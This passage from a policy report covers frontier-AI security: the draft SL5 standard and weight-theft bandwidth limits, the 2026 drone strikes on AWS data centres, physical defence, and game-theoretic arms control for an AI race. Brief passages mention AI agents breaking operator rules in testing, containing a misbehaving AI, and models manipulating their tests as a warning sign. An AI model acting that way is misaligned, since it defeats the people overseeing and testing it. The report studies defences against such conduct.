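Both figures assume the thief uses the whole connection, which would block legitimate traffic, and somebody would probably notice. A thief who used only a tenth of the slower connection to stay hidden would need two and a half years, by which time the developer would have trained better models.

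Useful work can continue under such a limit. A connection of one megabit per second carries about 20,000 words of plain text a second, enough for a thousand AI agents each writing 20 words a second. Developers can save capacity by keeping a model's intermediate reasoning in the enclave and sending out only its conclusions. Anything too large for the connection has to travel on encrypted drives under physical protection. The draft does not specify a speed, because the right speed depends on the size of the model and how much delay a developer needs.

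The limit protects little besides large files. It cannot stop someone from carrying a drive out of the building, and it does little if a dangerous model is small. In the 93 days it takes to copy the weights, the same connection could carry about 170 billion words of the model's answers, which a spy could collect and use for distillation.

Ideas are smaller still, and a one-page description of a better training method would cross the slow connection in about a fortieth of a second. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) examines how to protect this kind of know-how, which can leak through a few lines of code, a short conversation or a glimpse of a screen. It mainly recommends dividing the knowledge so that few people ever hold a complete insight, and it proposes five security levels for insights to match RAND's levels for weights. As AI systems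 take over more of the research, a rival might gain as much from the methods as from any single set of weights.

Limiting outgoing data does not prevent tampering, which happens through incoming data. Thiergart and colleagues want companies to hold all outside data in a separate staging area, screen it automatically and have people review anything suspicious. They admit that no available method reliably detects poisoned data from a sophisticated attacker. This is a serious gap, because developers have to keep bringing in new data to train new models.

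SL5 would also do little to protect a model that a company offers to customers. The isolated network has no public connections, so the company would have to serve customers from another copy somewhere less secure. The draft suits models that a developer keeps to itself, at least for a while.

### What governments have done so far

There has been no official security standard for AI data centres. FAI reviewed the most widely used security standards and found that they were not designed for AI training. Security teams usually inspect the traffic that enters and leaves a data centre, but in a training cluster most traffic flows between accelerators inside the building, often too fast for the usual tools to examine. Operators may also hesitate to shut down a suspicious machine because the lost computing time is so expensive.

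NIST has begun to fill the gap with a draft publication, SP 800-239, which it released on 27 July 2026 and opened for comment until 25 September. In it, Guo and Tomlinson compare AI data centres with scientific supercomputers, for which NIST already has security guidance, and look for threats that the guidance misses. An AI data centre takes in more outside data and may have to handle a constant stream of requests from customers. Several customers may share the same chips without being sure what the others are running.

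Guo and Tomlinson recommend that operators record questions and answers to spot distillation, and that a person approve any new model before it goes into service. They also mention that some high-security sites could limit how fast data enters and leaves. However, their draft covers only the computing environment and leaves buildings, power and cooling, supply chains and staff to a related project. Those include several of the areas where Thiergart and colleagues found the longest lead times.

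NIST (2026) also held a workshop on 22 and 23 July. Thiergart presented the SL5 standard, Jair Aguirre of RAND presented one for SL3, and Tomlinson described CAISI's framework for a future standard. SL3 is a more realistic goal for the next year or two, but it is not meant to stop a state. ETSI, a European standards body, released baseline security requirements for AI computing platforms in June, according to SecurityWorldMarket's *ETSI releases standard on Securing AI computing platforms* (2026).

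US Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 6601 ("Artificial Intelligence security guidance")* (2025) requires the director of the NSA to write guidance on protecting advanced AI from theft or sabotage by foreign governments. The guidance must identify weak points, including the parts of the supply chain and development process that would help an adversary catch up, and suggest ways to detect attacks and recover from them. The NSA may work with companies that volunteer and may provide them with computing resources.

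Section 6601 sets no deadline and does not oblige companies to follow the advice. It also allows the NSA to classify the guidance, so outsiders might be unable to judge whether it was adequate. Section 1513 of the same act has more force. It requires the Defense Department to write cyber and physical security standards for the AI it adopts and to put them into its contracts, as Kraus explains in *Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling* (2026). An AI company that wants military business would then have to comply.

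NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) covers a related problem. It contains ten voluntary practices for incidents in which AI agents break their operator's rules during training or testing. Its definition includes only agents that nobody told to misbehave, so an agent acting on a foreign spy's instructions would fall outside it, though much of the advice on monitoring and shutdown would still apply.

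### Where the companies stand

Companies promise security more readily than they report their current level of it. Eleven published company safety policies include the protection of model weights, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, but that commitment does not show which level of RAND's scale a company has reached. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a newsletter commentary, puts leading AI companies at roughly SL3, but this is an outsider's estimate and could be too high or too low.

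Known incidents fit an estimate in that range. In 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and obtained information about its technology. IAPS reports that OpenAI judged the hacker to be acting alone and did not notify the authorities. In April 2026, on the day Anthropic announced the limited release of its Mythos Preview model, a group of unauthorised users reportedly reached the model through access that the company had given a contractor. Neither case is a known theft of weights, but the first involved the kind of know-how that a bandwidth limit cannot protect.

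The companies are probably some way from SL5. The SL5 Task Force says in *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* that current best practice falls short of it and that, on the present path, companies are unlikely to reach it before AI research is automated. The group exists to promote SL5, so it has an interest in stressing the gap, but its work has involved security staff from the companies.

### What security costs

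Tight security slows research. In an enclave, researchers have to wait for tests and a signature before running any code that touches the weights. At the highest levels, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect restrictions on remote work, travel and communication, in a field where people are used to talking freely. Some talented researchers might prefer to work elsewhere.

Thiergart and colleagues do not estimate the slowdown, but invented figures show why its size matters. A developer that is six months ahead of a foreign rival and works 10% more slowly for two years would lose 2.4 months of its lead. If a theft at the end of that period would have erased the full six months, the security is worth the delay as long as the chance of theft was above 40% without it and close to zero with it. At a 25% slowdown, the developer would lose all six months even without a theft. The case for SL5 therefore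 depends heavily on whether engineers can make it convenient, which is why the draft allows quick experiments outside the enclaves.

Companies also consider only their own losses when deciding how much to spend on security. If a hostile state steals a model and uses it to attack power grids, most of the damage falls on other people, so IAPS expects companies to spend too little. In *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies*, Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026) conclude that Washington must treat the security of these companies as a national responsibility. But government involvement doesn't guarantee security, and IAPS acknowledges that foreign hackers frequently breach even high-security government systems.

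IAPS finds that security features are simpler and cheaper to include when a data centre is built than to add later, and some cannot be added later at all. Companies are building data centres at a record pace, so delay makes security more expensive. A site that opens in 2027 without shielded rooms, and with chips that lack the right protections, may never reach SL5 without major reconstruction. A government could reasonably pay for a few SL5 sites and leave the rest at SL3, since only the most dangerous unreleased models need the highest protection.

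Better security could also speed up the race between states. Fear of theft is a reason to hold back a dangerous advance, and officials may already have acted on it. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reported that the agency was trying to slow AI work that threatens encryption. Lotz adds that the agency feared China would steal the work and use it to break codes. The NSA denied slowing anything down and said its cooperation with the companies lets them build "at full speed with confidence". If it does, better security without a treaty would remove one reason for caution without reducing the pressure to hurry.

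The argument about the race is a weak reason to delay security, because theft intensifies the race too. It is a good reason to seek a treaty as well, but a treaty would also need security, because a government that agreed to slow down would not want the other side to use the time to steal its best model. Many of the defences against spies would also help to contain a misbehaving AI system, although Thiergart and colleagues have not yet written measures specifically for that purpose.

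Thiergart and colleagues expect states to want either to acquire a rival's most powerful AI or to stop the rival from having it. A government that cannot steal the weights might therefore decide to destroy the data centre with drones or missiles, which an enclave cannot stop.

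## Who should defend data centres from physical attack?

On 1 March 2026, Iranian drones struck Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and damaged another in Bahrain, in retaliation for an American and Israeli military campaign. According to *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, a commentary from the British defence institute RUSI, this was the first attack with physical weapons on the public cloud (computers that a company rents out to many customers). Governments with frontier AI sites on their territory now have to decide how much responsibility to take for defending them.

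### What the strikes destroyed

Accounts of the attack differ on basic facts, so Amazon's statements are the best guide. On 2 March its cloud division, Amazon Web Services (AWS), said that drones had directly struck two facilities in the UAE and that another strike had landed close enough to a facility in Bahrain to damage it. The blasts damaged the buildings and cut their power, and water used to fight the fires caused more damage. Pingoru's *Amazon Web Services incident* (2026) preserves the full statement. RUSI puts the UAE strikes before sunrise, but the first AWS notice gives a time equivalent to about 4:30 p.m. there. In that notice, quoted in 404 Media's *Amazon Data Centers on Fire After Iranian Missile Strikes on Dubai*, AWS mentioned only "objects" that caused "sparks and fire".

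*Iran's revenge* (Chan, 2026) explains that AWS groups its data centres into regions and divides each region into at least three zones, which are physically separate but within 100 kilometres of one another. If one data centre fails, others take over its work. The drones badly impaired two of the three UAE zones at once. According to the news site EnterpriseAM, the ride-hailing app Careem, the food-delivery app Talabat and the trading app Sarwa all had trouble but were soon running again. EnterpriseAM was also knocked offline, and came back after moving to another AWS region and restoring missing data by hand.

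The data centres fared much worse than the apps. In April, damage to a second zone in Bahrain took the whole region offline. A ceasefire in June collapsed in July, and Iranian state media then claimed that cruise missiles had destroyed the Bahrain site, according to Tom's Hardware's *Amazon data center in Bahrain struck and destroyed by Iranian cruise missiles*. *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain* (Markovic, 2026) reports that AWS announced on 15 September that it could not recover data held only in Bahrain or only in one of the UAE zones. AWS said it would next update customers on Bahrain in early 2027. Its UAE notice, reproduced by the outage tracker StatusGator, lists all three zones as affected, including the one that had worked normally in March. The outage therefore lasted days for a customer with copies abroad but was permanent for anyone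 without them.

Analysts disagree about what Iran wanted and whether it succeeded. Iran's Fars News Agency said the attack on Bahrain was meant to identify how data centres support enemy military and intelligence work. RUSI thinks it highly unlikely that Iran knew whether American or Israeli forces used these buildings. It suggests Iran also wanted to scare off investors, use up its neighbours' air defences and disrupt daily life.

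In *The Impact of the Iran War on the Gulf's Grand AI Plans*, Soliman (2026) argues that the attempt to scare investors failed because the Gulf still has patient state money, cheap energy and a good location for serving South Asia and East Africa. Four months later, The Straits Times reported in *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026) that the UAE would probably split its planned five-gigawatt AI campus into a network of sites across the country. G42, the Emirati company leading the project, replied that work was progressing as planned. These accounts are more compatible than they seem, since the UAE is still building and Soliman had himself recommended spreading out the sites.

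### Why a bank recovers faster than a training run

One server can process a card payment without waiting for thousands of others, so a bank can keep a second copy of its accounts in another country and send customers there when the first site fails. Copies within one region are not enough in a war. TeleGeography's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* explains that the simultaneous strikes broke recovery plans that relied on several zones in one region. Murat Kantarcioglu, a computer scientist at Virginia Tech, considers copies in distant regions the cheapest protection for data (Jones, 2026, *Data centers are caught in the crossfire of the Iran war*).

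Training a large model is a single calculation split across tens of thousands of accelerators, which must combine their results after each step before any of them can start the next. *The Invisible Backbone* (2026), a report from the nonprofit Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), compares such a cluster to a synchronised supercomputer, in which even small losses of data on the network can stall the run. To take over the work, the developer would need another site of similar size, not just a few spare servers abroad. A spare for the New Carlisle campus would cost another $35 billion.

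Checkpoints saved during the run reduce the loss but do not replace the chips. Suppose a training run takes 90 days and a missile destroys the site on day 60. If the developer sends a checkpoint abroad every hour, it loses at most an hour of training. But if its next-largest site has a fifth of the computing power, the remaining 30 days of training will take 150 days.

Protecting checkpoints against theft makes it harder to store copies off site. Checkpoints are too large for the slow connection in the draft SL5 standard, so a developer that followed it would have to send them out on encrypted drives under guard, probably less often than every hour. Each extra copy would also be another target for theft.

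Finished models are easier to disperse than training runs. Copies at ten sites can serve different customers or work on different research problems, so losing one site reduces output by about a tenth. Dispersal would protect training equally well only if developers learned to split a single run efficiently across distant sites. Dispersal also increases the number of sites that need guarding.

### Concrete, generators and interceptors

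Operators can build data centres underground. Larry Hall, whose company sells bunkers, told Jones that a new underground data centre in the United States costs more than $2,000 per square foot, about twice as much as one above ground. A shelter the size of an average data centre might cost $200 million before power, cooling and servers. That is less than 1% of the $30 billion price of the UAE campus's first gigawatt, although a site that large would need many such shelters.

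The delay from building underground may matter more than the extra cost. Hall expects an underground site to take more than three years to build, compared with one and a half to three years above ground. At the pace Epoch AI has measured, the record for the largest data centre would more than triple during a one-year delay.

Much of what keeps a data centre running cannot easily be put in a bunker. Chillers have to release heat outdoors, and power lines and fibre cables have to enter from outside. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, points out that destroying some of the chillers can take a site offline without damaging the servers (Kahn, 2026, *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain*). ARI is especially worried about the large, often lightly guarded transformers and substations that serve AI sites. A single armed attacker can damage some substations, and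 losing one could shut a data centre for months.

Most AI data centres have only short-term backup power. More fuel and spare transformers would help in a long blackout, but emergency services can also switch off the generators. After the UAE strike, the fire department shut off both the mains supply and the generators while it put out the fire, and AWS had to wait for permission to turn them back on.

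Air defence can stop a weapon before it reaches any of this equipment. Soliman describes two ways to organise it. A state can place dedicated interceptors around its largest data centres, or it can rely on the national system that protects cities, bases and power plants. Dedicated defences have less ground to cover. A national system protects more people, but it costs more and may let more weapons through.

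By 6 May, Iran had launched 5,208 drones during the war, and 253 had hit something. The defenders had therefore stopped about 95% of the drones, as well as 93% of the ballistic missiles. Soliman concludes that defending AI data centres is "eminently feasible at present".

The percentages are less reassuring for a single valuable target. If each drone has a 4.9% chance of getting through, independently of the others, an attacker who sends 14 has an even chance of landing at least one. With 50 drones the chance is 92%, or about 40% if each drone has only a 1% chance of getting through. A dedicated battery might do better than the national average, but a large swarm might exhaust its interceptors. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) also warns that reinforced buildings, jamming and air defence may not reliably protect a site against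 sustained attacks by cheap drones.

The UAE is considering most of these measures together, including interceptors, jamming equipment, blast-resistant concrete, and extra power and cooling. It may also put the most sensitive data inside mountains. Combining the measures makes sense because each covers a different failure. Thick walls can limit the damage from the few drones that get through, and spare cooling can keep the site running after a hit outside the walls.

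### Who may disable a drone

A data-centre operator can reinforce its buildings with concrete without legal authority to use force, but it needs that authority to bring down drones. American law treats a drone as an aircraft, so a company that shoots one down risks criminal charges, and communications law forbids it to jam the radio link. Private guards can watch for drones and call for help. Congress has given a few federal departments the power to disable drones and has begun to share it with trained state and local police.

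There are good reasons to keep such weapons out of private hands. A falling drone can hurt people, jamming can disrupt other radio users, and most drones near a data centre probably belong to hobbyists or photographers. But if a drone is two minutes away, help that takes twenty minutes will arrive too late. The state could station trained officers at the few most important sites and charge the data centre operators for them, which would leave the decision to use force with people who answer to the public.

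When a data centre is abroad, the host country's armed forces have to defend it. RUSI asks whether governments should require physical protection for data centres that foreign companies own, and what those companies should owe in return. Few states know which data centres their essential services depend on, so most would struggle to decide which to defend first.

The laws of war also offer some protection, but military use weakens it. An army may lawfully attack a data centre that the enemy's military owns, but not a purely civilian one. If a site serves both, an attacker must show that the military benefit outweighs the harm to civilians, which is difficult when cloud companies do not disclose where each customer's work runs. The US military uses AWS, including to run Anthropic's Claude for some intelligence work, according to Kahn. Moving military work to separate buildings would give civilian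 data centres a clearer claim to protection, at least against an enemy that respects the law.

### Designating AI as critical infrastructure

ARI wants the president to designate AI as a critical infrastructure sector, a status that 16 American sectors already have. The AI sector would include models, data centres, chipmakers and the systems that deliver AI to customers. ARI applies a four-part test from the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA): the assets must serve a common function, their loss must do grave damage, existing arrangements must manage the risk poorly, and government coordination must help. ARI argues that AI passes the test because a few models support services in many other sectors.

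Johnson (2026) explains in *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* that designation gives companies access to federal help with incidents, security software and threat intelligence, often free of charge. It does not supply interceptors, so against physical attack it would mainly help with planning. A lead agency could work out which substations matter most and who would repair them. ARI proposes CISA for that role. Matt Hayden, a former Homeland Security official, expects agencies to fight over who leads and thinks the government might instead cover frontier models through an existing sector such as information technology.

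Taxpayers could reasonably ask why they should help some of the world's richest companies. *AWS 'Unable To Restore' Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026) reports that Amazon alone has committed $220 billion to capital spending in 2026. ARI argues for public involvement because an attack could also disable hospitals, utilities and government offices that depend on the same models. That risk justifies a public role in setting standards and sharing intelligence, but not in paying for a company's walls. Soliman would include security in the price of a project from the start, and the government could make federal protection conditional on the operator's own spending.

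Designation could also give officials a reason to watch people who oppose data centres. WIRED obtained more than 1,000 pages of unpublished reports in which the Department of Homeland Security, the FBI and regional intelligence centres described anti-technology activists as an emerging threat. WIRED called the category "worryingly broad", as quoted in AlterNet's *Ex-Pentagon official warns of national security risks from industry Trump won't regulate*. Opposition to data centres is ordinary politics in much of the United States, where some counties have temporarily banned new construction and several states are considering similar bans.

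Security officials can reply that sabotage is a real danger and that one person can damage a substation. But cameras, fences and drone detectors protect a substation without anyone keeping files on people who attend a planning meeting. A designation law could fund site security and allow investigations of individuals only on evidence that they are planning violence.

### Keeping the most important sites at home

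Another option is to keep the most valuable data centres out of places where war is likely. Brookings is asking which kinds of computing should be allowed in which countries, and plans to develop a framework over nine months. It does not call for a general ban on building frontier data centres overseas. Google's charitable arm funds the project, which is a possible conflict of interest because Google builds data centres, though Brookings says its authors reach their own conclusions.

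Besides drones, Brookings is concerned about host governments, which can use their own laws to demand data or change how a site operates. They can also use American dependence on the site as leverage in a dispute. Moving the computing elsewhere would be slow and expensive. Brookings compares this dependence to the world's reliance on Taiwan for advanced chips, though it doubts that data centres will become as concentrated.

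The United States could require companies to keep training and internal research on the most capable models at home, while letting them serve foreign customers from nearby. This partial restriction is attractive because location matters more for serving customers than for training. Customers notice delays, and Soliman estimates that a request from South Asia takes 25 to 40 milliseconds to travel to the Gulf and back, compared with 150 to 200 to the American east coast. Training is harder to back up, but it is also easier to keep at home because it can happen almost anywhere with enough power.

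A strict rule would still have drawbacks. Grid connections can take years in parts of the United States and local opposition is growing, while Gulf states offer land, energy and capital. In July 2025, before the war, CNAS (2025) recommended that Washington keep developing secure data centres with the UAE and Saudi Arabia, with safeguards to stop them from overtaking the United States in compute. The strikes weaken the case for putting a unique training site there much more than the case for hosting ordinary customer services that have copies elsewhere.

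### Partnership or government project

Philip Zelikow and co-authors at the Hoover Institution, a think tank at Stanford University, have proposed a public-private partnership. In such a partnership, companies could keep building models while the government provided air defence, intelligence and security clearances. With several companies still operating, no single site or chain of command would control all frontier AI. But the companies would still have their own interests, and one might accept federal protection while resisting inspections or expensive delays. The government would need a contract that let it withdraw support or take over security if the company failed to do its part.

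A government project would go further. In June 2026 Representative Pat Harrigan of North Carolina filed an amendment to the annual defence bill that would have the Pentagon assess the value of a "centralized, highly secure, Department-led project" to develop artificial general intelligence. The assessment would cover the project's location, staff, chain of command, physical security and emergency plans. *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (Harrigan, 2026) would not authorise the project itself. Filing it was only a first step towards law, because the House Rules Committee decides which amendments the House may debate.

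Such a project would settle who guards the building, since soldiers could defend it as they defend a missile base. It would also make the building a lawful military target and put more of the country's AI capability in one place. The planned UAE campus has the same problem on a smaller scale. Its first site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops. Iran has attacked the base during the war and threatened the campus.

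The larger objection is that a president who controlled the only frontier AI project could use it to spy on citizens, influence elections or direct the armed forces without depending on people who might refuse an unlawful order. Supporters can answer that private control is dangerous too, since a company with far more capable models than anyone else would gain great power without winning an election. Congress could also divide authority over a public project, give independent inspectors access and require several officials to approve dangerous uses. Those checks would be hardest to enforce in a secret military programme, where few outsiders could see whether anyone was following them. A partnership with several companies avoids some of that risk, which is a good reason to try it first.

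None of these arrangements would let a government stop every drone or missile. Some states may threaten a rival's data centres to deter it from racing ahead in AI. The sites would be safest if rivals had agreed not to attack them and had less reason to do so.

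## Why are arms-control agreements rare, and would AI be different?

States mostly arm without agreed limits, even though rivals would usually gain by limiting their weapons together, since each would save money and keep its position relative to the other. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) puts states' military spending in 2016 at $2.7 trillion, about 2.2% of the world's output. Many existing agreements are fragile, and Uppsala University (2026) found that nearly 40% have no oversight.

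### The race as a game

Suppose the United States and China must each choose whether to race towards a very powerful AI system or hold back. Each cell below lists the American payoff first and the Chinese payoff second, in arbitrary units.

| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **US races** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Suppose the United States and China face a prisoner's dilemma. The United States does better by racing whether China holds back (a payoff of 5 for racing, 3 for holding back) or races (1 for racing, 0 for holding back). The same is true for China, so both race and get 1 each, although each would get 3 if both held back. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) models the AI race this way. It defines a state's security as its own capability minus some multiple of its rival's, so a state that pauses alone for safety becomes less secure at once,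 while the danger from an uncontrolled system lies in the future.

Now suppose that if one or both states race, there is a 15% chance of an uncontrolled system that makes each state lose 20 units, whoever built it. Each state's expected payoff is then 3 units lower in all of those cases.

| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US holds back** | 3, 3 | −3, 2 |
| **US races** | 2, −3 | −2, −2 |

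In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2025) describe a trust dilemma in which the United States does better by holding back if China holds back, and by racing if China races. Mutual restraint is stable as long as each side expects it of the other.

The first game becomes the second if the players believe that racing alone would add more expected harm from a loss of control than it would bring in advantage. In the tables, racing alone brings 2 extra units, so at a 15% risk of losing control, the game changes once that loss would do more than about 13 units of harm.

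Katzke and Futerman argue that anyone who accepts the usual case for racing should already hold this belief. The premise of that case is that superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability in nearly every field, could overpower a nuclear-armed state. If so, losing control of it would also threaten the state that built it. But they concede that a rational government might still race. Suppose it estimates a 10% chance of losing control of its own system, and a 20% chance that China will build one if it holds back. If it considers the two outcomes equally bad, it will race unless an agreement can bring the chance of China building one below 10%.

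Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, work out when a state would pause if its rival did. They measure the cost of losing control, C, against the value of winning safely, which they set at 1. The winner's advantage, W, runs from 0 to 1, where 1 means that the winner takes everything. With a 15% risk from racing and little uncertainty about what it takes to build superintelligence, their formula comes to roughly:

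C > 5.2 × W × L − 1

L is the state's chance of losing if neither side cuts corners. For equal rivals in a winner-takes-all race, the threshold is 1.6, meaning that losing control must look 1.6 times as bad as winning looks good. If W is 0.7, the threshold falls to 0.8. Above 8.9, each rival would pause even if the other raced. The 15% is estimated from surveys of AI researchers. Two of the paper's authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns to prohibit superintelligence.

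It is unclear what the US and Chinese governments believe about superintelligence. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) finds that so far only Washington appears to be promoting the idea of a race to build it. Critics of a moratorium note that Eddie Wu, Alibaba's chief executive, has announced a superintelligence roadmap with more than $53 billion of investment. A company's plan is weaker evidence than a government's policy, but a nervous rival might respond before finding out whether the plan reflects government policy.

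States in a trust dilemma can cooperate without being certain that the other will. In the second table, the United States should hold back if it is more than 50% confident that China will. If losing control would reduce its payoff by 40 units instead of 20, 20% confidence is enough. Inspections can provide some of that confidence, but *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) points out that the gain from cooperating limits how much of a burden each state will accept for them.

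### Why states refuse inspectors

Coe and Vaynman argue that the usual explanation for why arms-control agreements are rare, fear of secret cheating, is incomplete because a state can prove that it is not arming by letting inspectors in. To explain why states refuse inspections, they use a model in which one state might arm and another watches it.

- Without a deal, the first state arms in secret, and the second may respond with its own build-up or an attack. Both pay for this.
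- A deal saves those costs. The watching state uses part of the saving to reward restraint, and stops the reward if it catches the other cheating.
- The first state keeps the deal only if cheating is likely enough to come to light. This "transparency requirement" sets a minimum level of inspection.
- Inspectors also learn things that would help in a war, such as where defences are weak. If they learn too much, the watching state gains more by exploiting the information than by keeping the deal. This "security requirement" sets a maximum.
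- If the minimum is higher than the maximum, no deal is possible, even though both states would benefit from one.

This conflict is called the transparency-security trade-off. Suppose a deal saves each side 10 units. A side that cheats successfully gets 30, and one that is caught gets nothing because the deal collapses. The chance of catching a cheat equals the share of relevant sites that inspectors can access, so 70% access gives a 70% chance. Full access would also reveal secrets worth 12 units to the inspecting side, and partial access a proportionate share.

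| Access | Expected gain from cheating | Gain from exploiting secrets | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 15 | 6 | Fails, because cheating pays |
| 70% | 9 | 8.4 | Succeeds |
| 80% | 6 | 9.6 | Succeeds |
| 90% | 3 | 10.8 | Fails, because exploiting secrets pays |

The deal works only when both gains are below 10, which requires an access level between about 67% and 83%. If the secrets were worth 24 units, the maximum would drop to 42%, below the 67% minimum, so no level of inspection would work.

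Coe and Vaynman's starkest case is Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had suspended its banned weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors. Saddam Hussein's palaces were big enough to hide weapons work, but he also lived in them, and the agency responsible for concealing the programmes also ran his personal security. Since the United States was trying to help Iraqis overthrow him, inspections could have put his life at risk. Senior American officials took this obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003.

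States can avoid the trade-off if they can catch enough cheating from outside with national technical means, such as satellites and signals intelligence. Between the world wars, spies could catch enough cheating on large warships, which took years to build and usually stood in the open, and the great powers limited these ships without inspections. They failed to limit land and air forces, partly because Britain feared that inspectors would discover how low its military stocks were. Coe and Vaynman's cases, which also include the Cold War, cover almost two-fifths of the world's military spending over two centuries. They show that the trade-off is common, though domestic politics and distrust may also have blocked some of these deals.

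One of their results is encouraging for AI. If inspections were perfect and revealed only whether a state was complying, a deal would be possible no matter how decisive the weapon was, because a state that cheated would gain no head start over one that had never signed. The question for AI is therefore how close inspections can come to this ideal.

### Would inspecting AI reveal too much?

Outsiders can see a large data centre, as spies could see a battleship under construction, but they cannot see which model it is training. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection from RAND and the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House, includes several contributors who doubt that traditional arms control can solve this problem.

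Vaynman and Tristan Volpe write there that AI is in a "dead zone". Its military and civilian uses look almost identical, so inspectors would have to examine it closely, but it is used so widely in the economy and armed forces that close inspection would reveal a great deal about both. An inspector of general-purpose AI might need to see algorithms, training data and plans for using the model, whereas an inspector at a nuclear power plant learns little about the country's army. Vaynman and Volpe propose a "cartel" of leading states and companies that would make military AI easier to recognise, for example by requiring it to run on distinct hardware.

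The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank, goes further and calls it a category error to treat AI as a weapon that states can count and cap. In its view, the real competition is over chips, factories, talent and energy, which arms control was never meant to handle.

Katzke and Futerman start from the same theory as Vaynman and Volpe but are more hopeful about a narrower treaty. They agree that limits on all AI would fail, but argue that a superintelligence project would need the very largest data centres, which would set it apart from most civilian AI, and that no economy would yet depend on the result. States could also keep such training away from the chips that run military AI. Miles Brundage, another contributor to the RAND collection, likewise considers verification feasible for frontier systems but not for the many smaller ones. For these reasons, a narrow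 treaty looks more workable than a broad one, as long as the most advanced training still needs a few enormous sites.

Even a narrow treaty could expose sensitive information. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) considers an agreement requiring the United States and China to declare in advance, and let monitors watch, any training run above a compute threshold. To check a run, monitors might ask about chip numbers, network traffic and how busy the machines are. The answers could reveal how quickly a country can mobilise its computing power, where its bottlenecks are and which sites do national-security work.

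AI makes analysts better at both detecting violations and spying. Software that spots a forbidden training run can also infer a laboratory's research schedule from a series of harmless-looking reports, especially when analysts combine them with satellite images and data on power use and hiring. *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) made a similar point about small satellites and AI. Daley adds that states must worry about what future systems could extract from data that states hand over today.

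In the numerical example, suppose new software catches 20% more cheating from the same access. The minimum access falls from 67% to 56%. But if the software also extracts 60% more intelligence, the maximum falls from 83% to 52%, which is below the minimum, so no deal is possible. Better tools help only if they improve detection at least about as much as they improve spying, or if engineers can improve detection without also improving spying.

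Daley fears a feedback loop in which a state worried about spying restricts its data, leaving its rival less certain and more insistent on access. Domestic opponents of the agreement can then present every imaginable way of cheating as proof that nobody can verify it, as opponents did in the long dispute over banning nuclear tests. Daley's main remedy is "filterability", which means separating proof of compliance from all other information and letting the inspected state check what the monitors collected, kept and passed on. Researchers have tested privacy-preserving methods of this kind on a few small tasks, but Daley considers them unproven against a state.

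### Parity or monopoly

Daley's agreement also depends on what the two sides think they are racing for. In a race for parity, any lead fades as the other side catches up, and each state mainly wants to avoid falling behind, so both might welcome early warning of the other's progress. In a race for a lasting monopoly, the winner can stop the loser from ever catching up, so early warning would help the follower and hurt the leader.

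Suppose winning a monopoly is worth 100 units, losing is worth −60, and the leader has a 60% chance of winning. Racing is then worth 36 units to the leader (0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 60) and 4 to the follower, so a deal worth 10 units to each would attract only the follower. If the stakes were a tenth as large, as they might be in a race for parity, racing would be worth 3.6 units to the leader and 0.4 to the follower, and both would accept the same deal. Fear of an uncontrolled system could also persuade the leader. If racing carried a 15% risk of losing control, the leader would prefer the deal even in the monopoly race if it valued that outcome at less than about −137 units.

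James Fearon, a political scientist who contributed to the RAND collection, doubts that AI will produce a military monopoly. Even a state with superintelligence could not safely invade a rival that might destroy several of its cities, and if it built perfect missile defences, the rival could smuggle in nuclear weapons. If Fearon is right, the state ahead in AI has less to lose from a deal, but its rival also has less reason to panic. Karl Mueller warns in the same volume that leaders act on what they believe, so a mistaken fear of monopoly could still provoke an attack.

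A leader that refuses limits may therefore have to convince its rival that it would not abuse its advantage. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) models how a leader might try to signal this to avoid a preventive war.

Roussel and colleagues find that sometimes the follower refuses to pause. In their model, if the leader has a 90% chance of winning, and losing control is between about 1 and 3.7 times as bad as winning is good, the leader pauses and the follower races. This differs from Daley's prediction because a leader that pauses in their model still wins about two times in three. A leader would probably accept limits more readily if they slowed both sides equally and preserved its lead, but the follower would then have more reason to cheat.

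### Agreement without trust

In the RAND collection, Sarah Kreps argues that transparency is also a prisoner's dilemma, because a state that opens its AI programme while its rival's stays secret may put itself at a disadvantage. She considers a long period of uncertainty more dangerous than fast, visible progress, which is an argument against slowing down. But she suggests that states could become more transparent in small, verifiable steps.

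Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, proposes an agreement for states that expect each other to cheat. Wagman used to run Israel's authority against money laundering and terrorist financing. Under her plan, the two governments would agree on warning signs, such as AI doing much more of the research on AI, models manipulating their tests, or a sudden rise in computing. They would slow or stop specified work if those signs showed that safeguards could not keep up with the danger. The plan would not require shared values or a permanent limit on the pace of AI development. Wagman accepts that perfect verification is impossible and wants cheating to be risky and expensive enough that compliance is the better choice.

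Penalties can replace some inspection. In the example with 10 units at stake, a cheat who is caught loses only the benefits of the deal. If the cheat also faced a penalty of 10 units, the minimum access would fall from 67% to 50%. A penalty above 18 units would make a deal possible even if the secrets were worth 24 units. This works only if a potential cheat believes the other side will impose the penalty.

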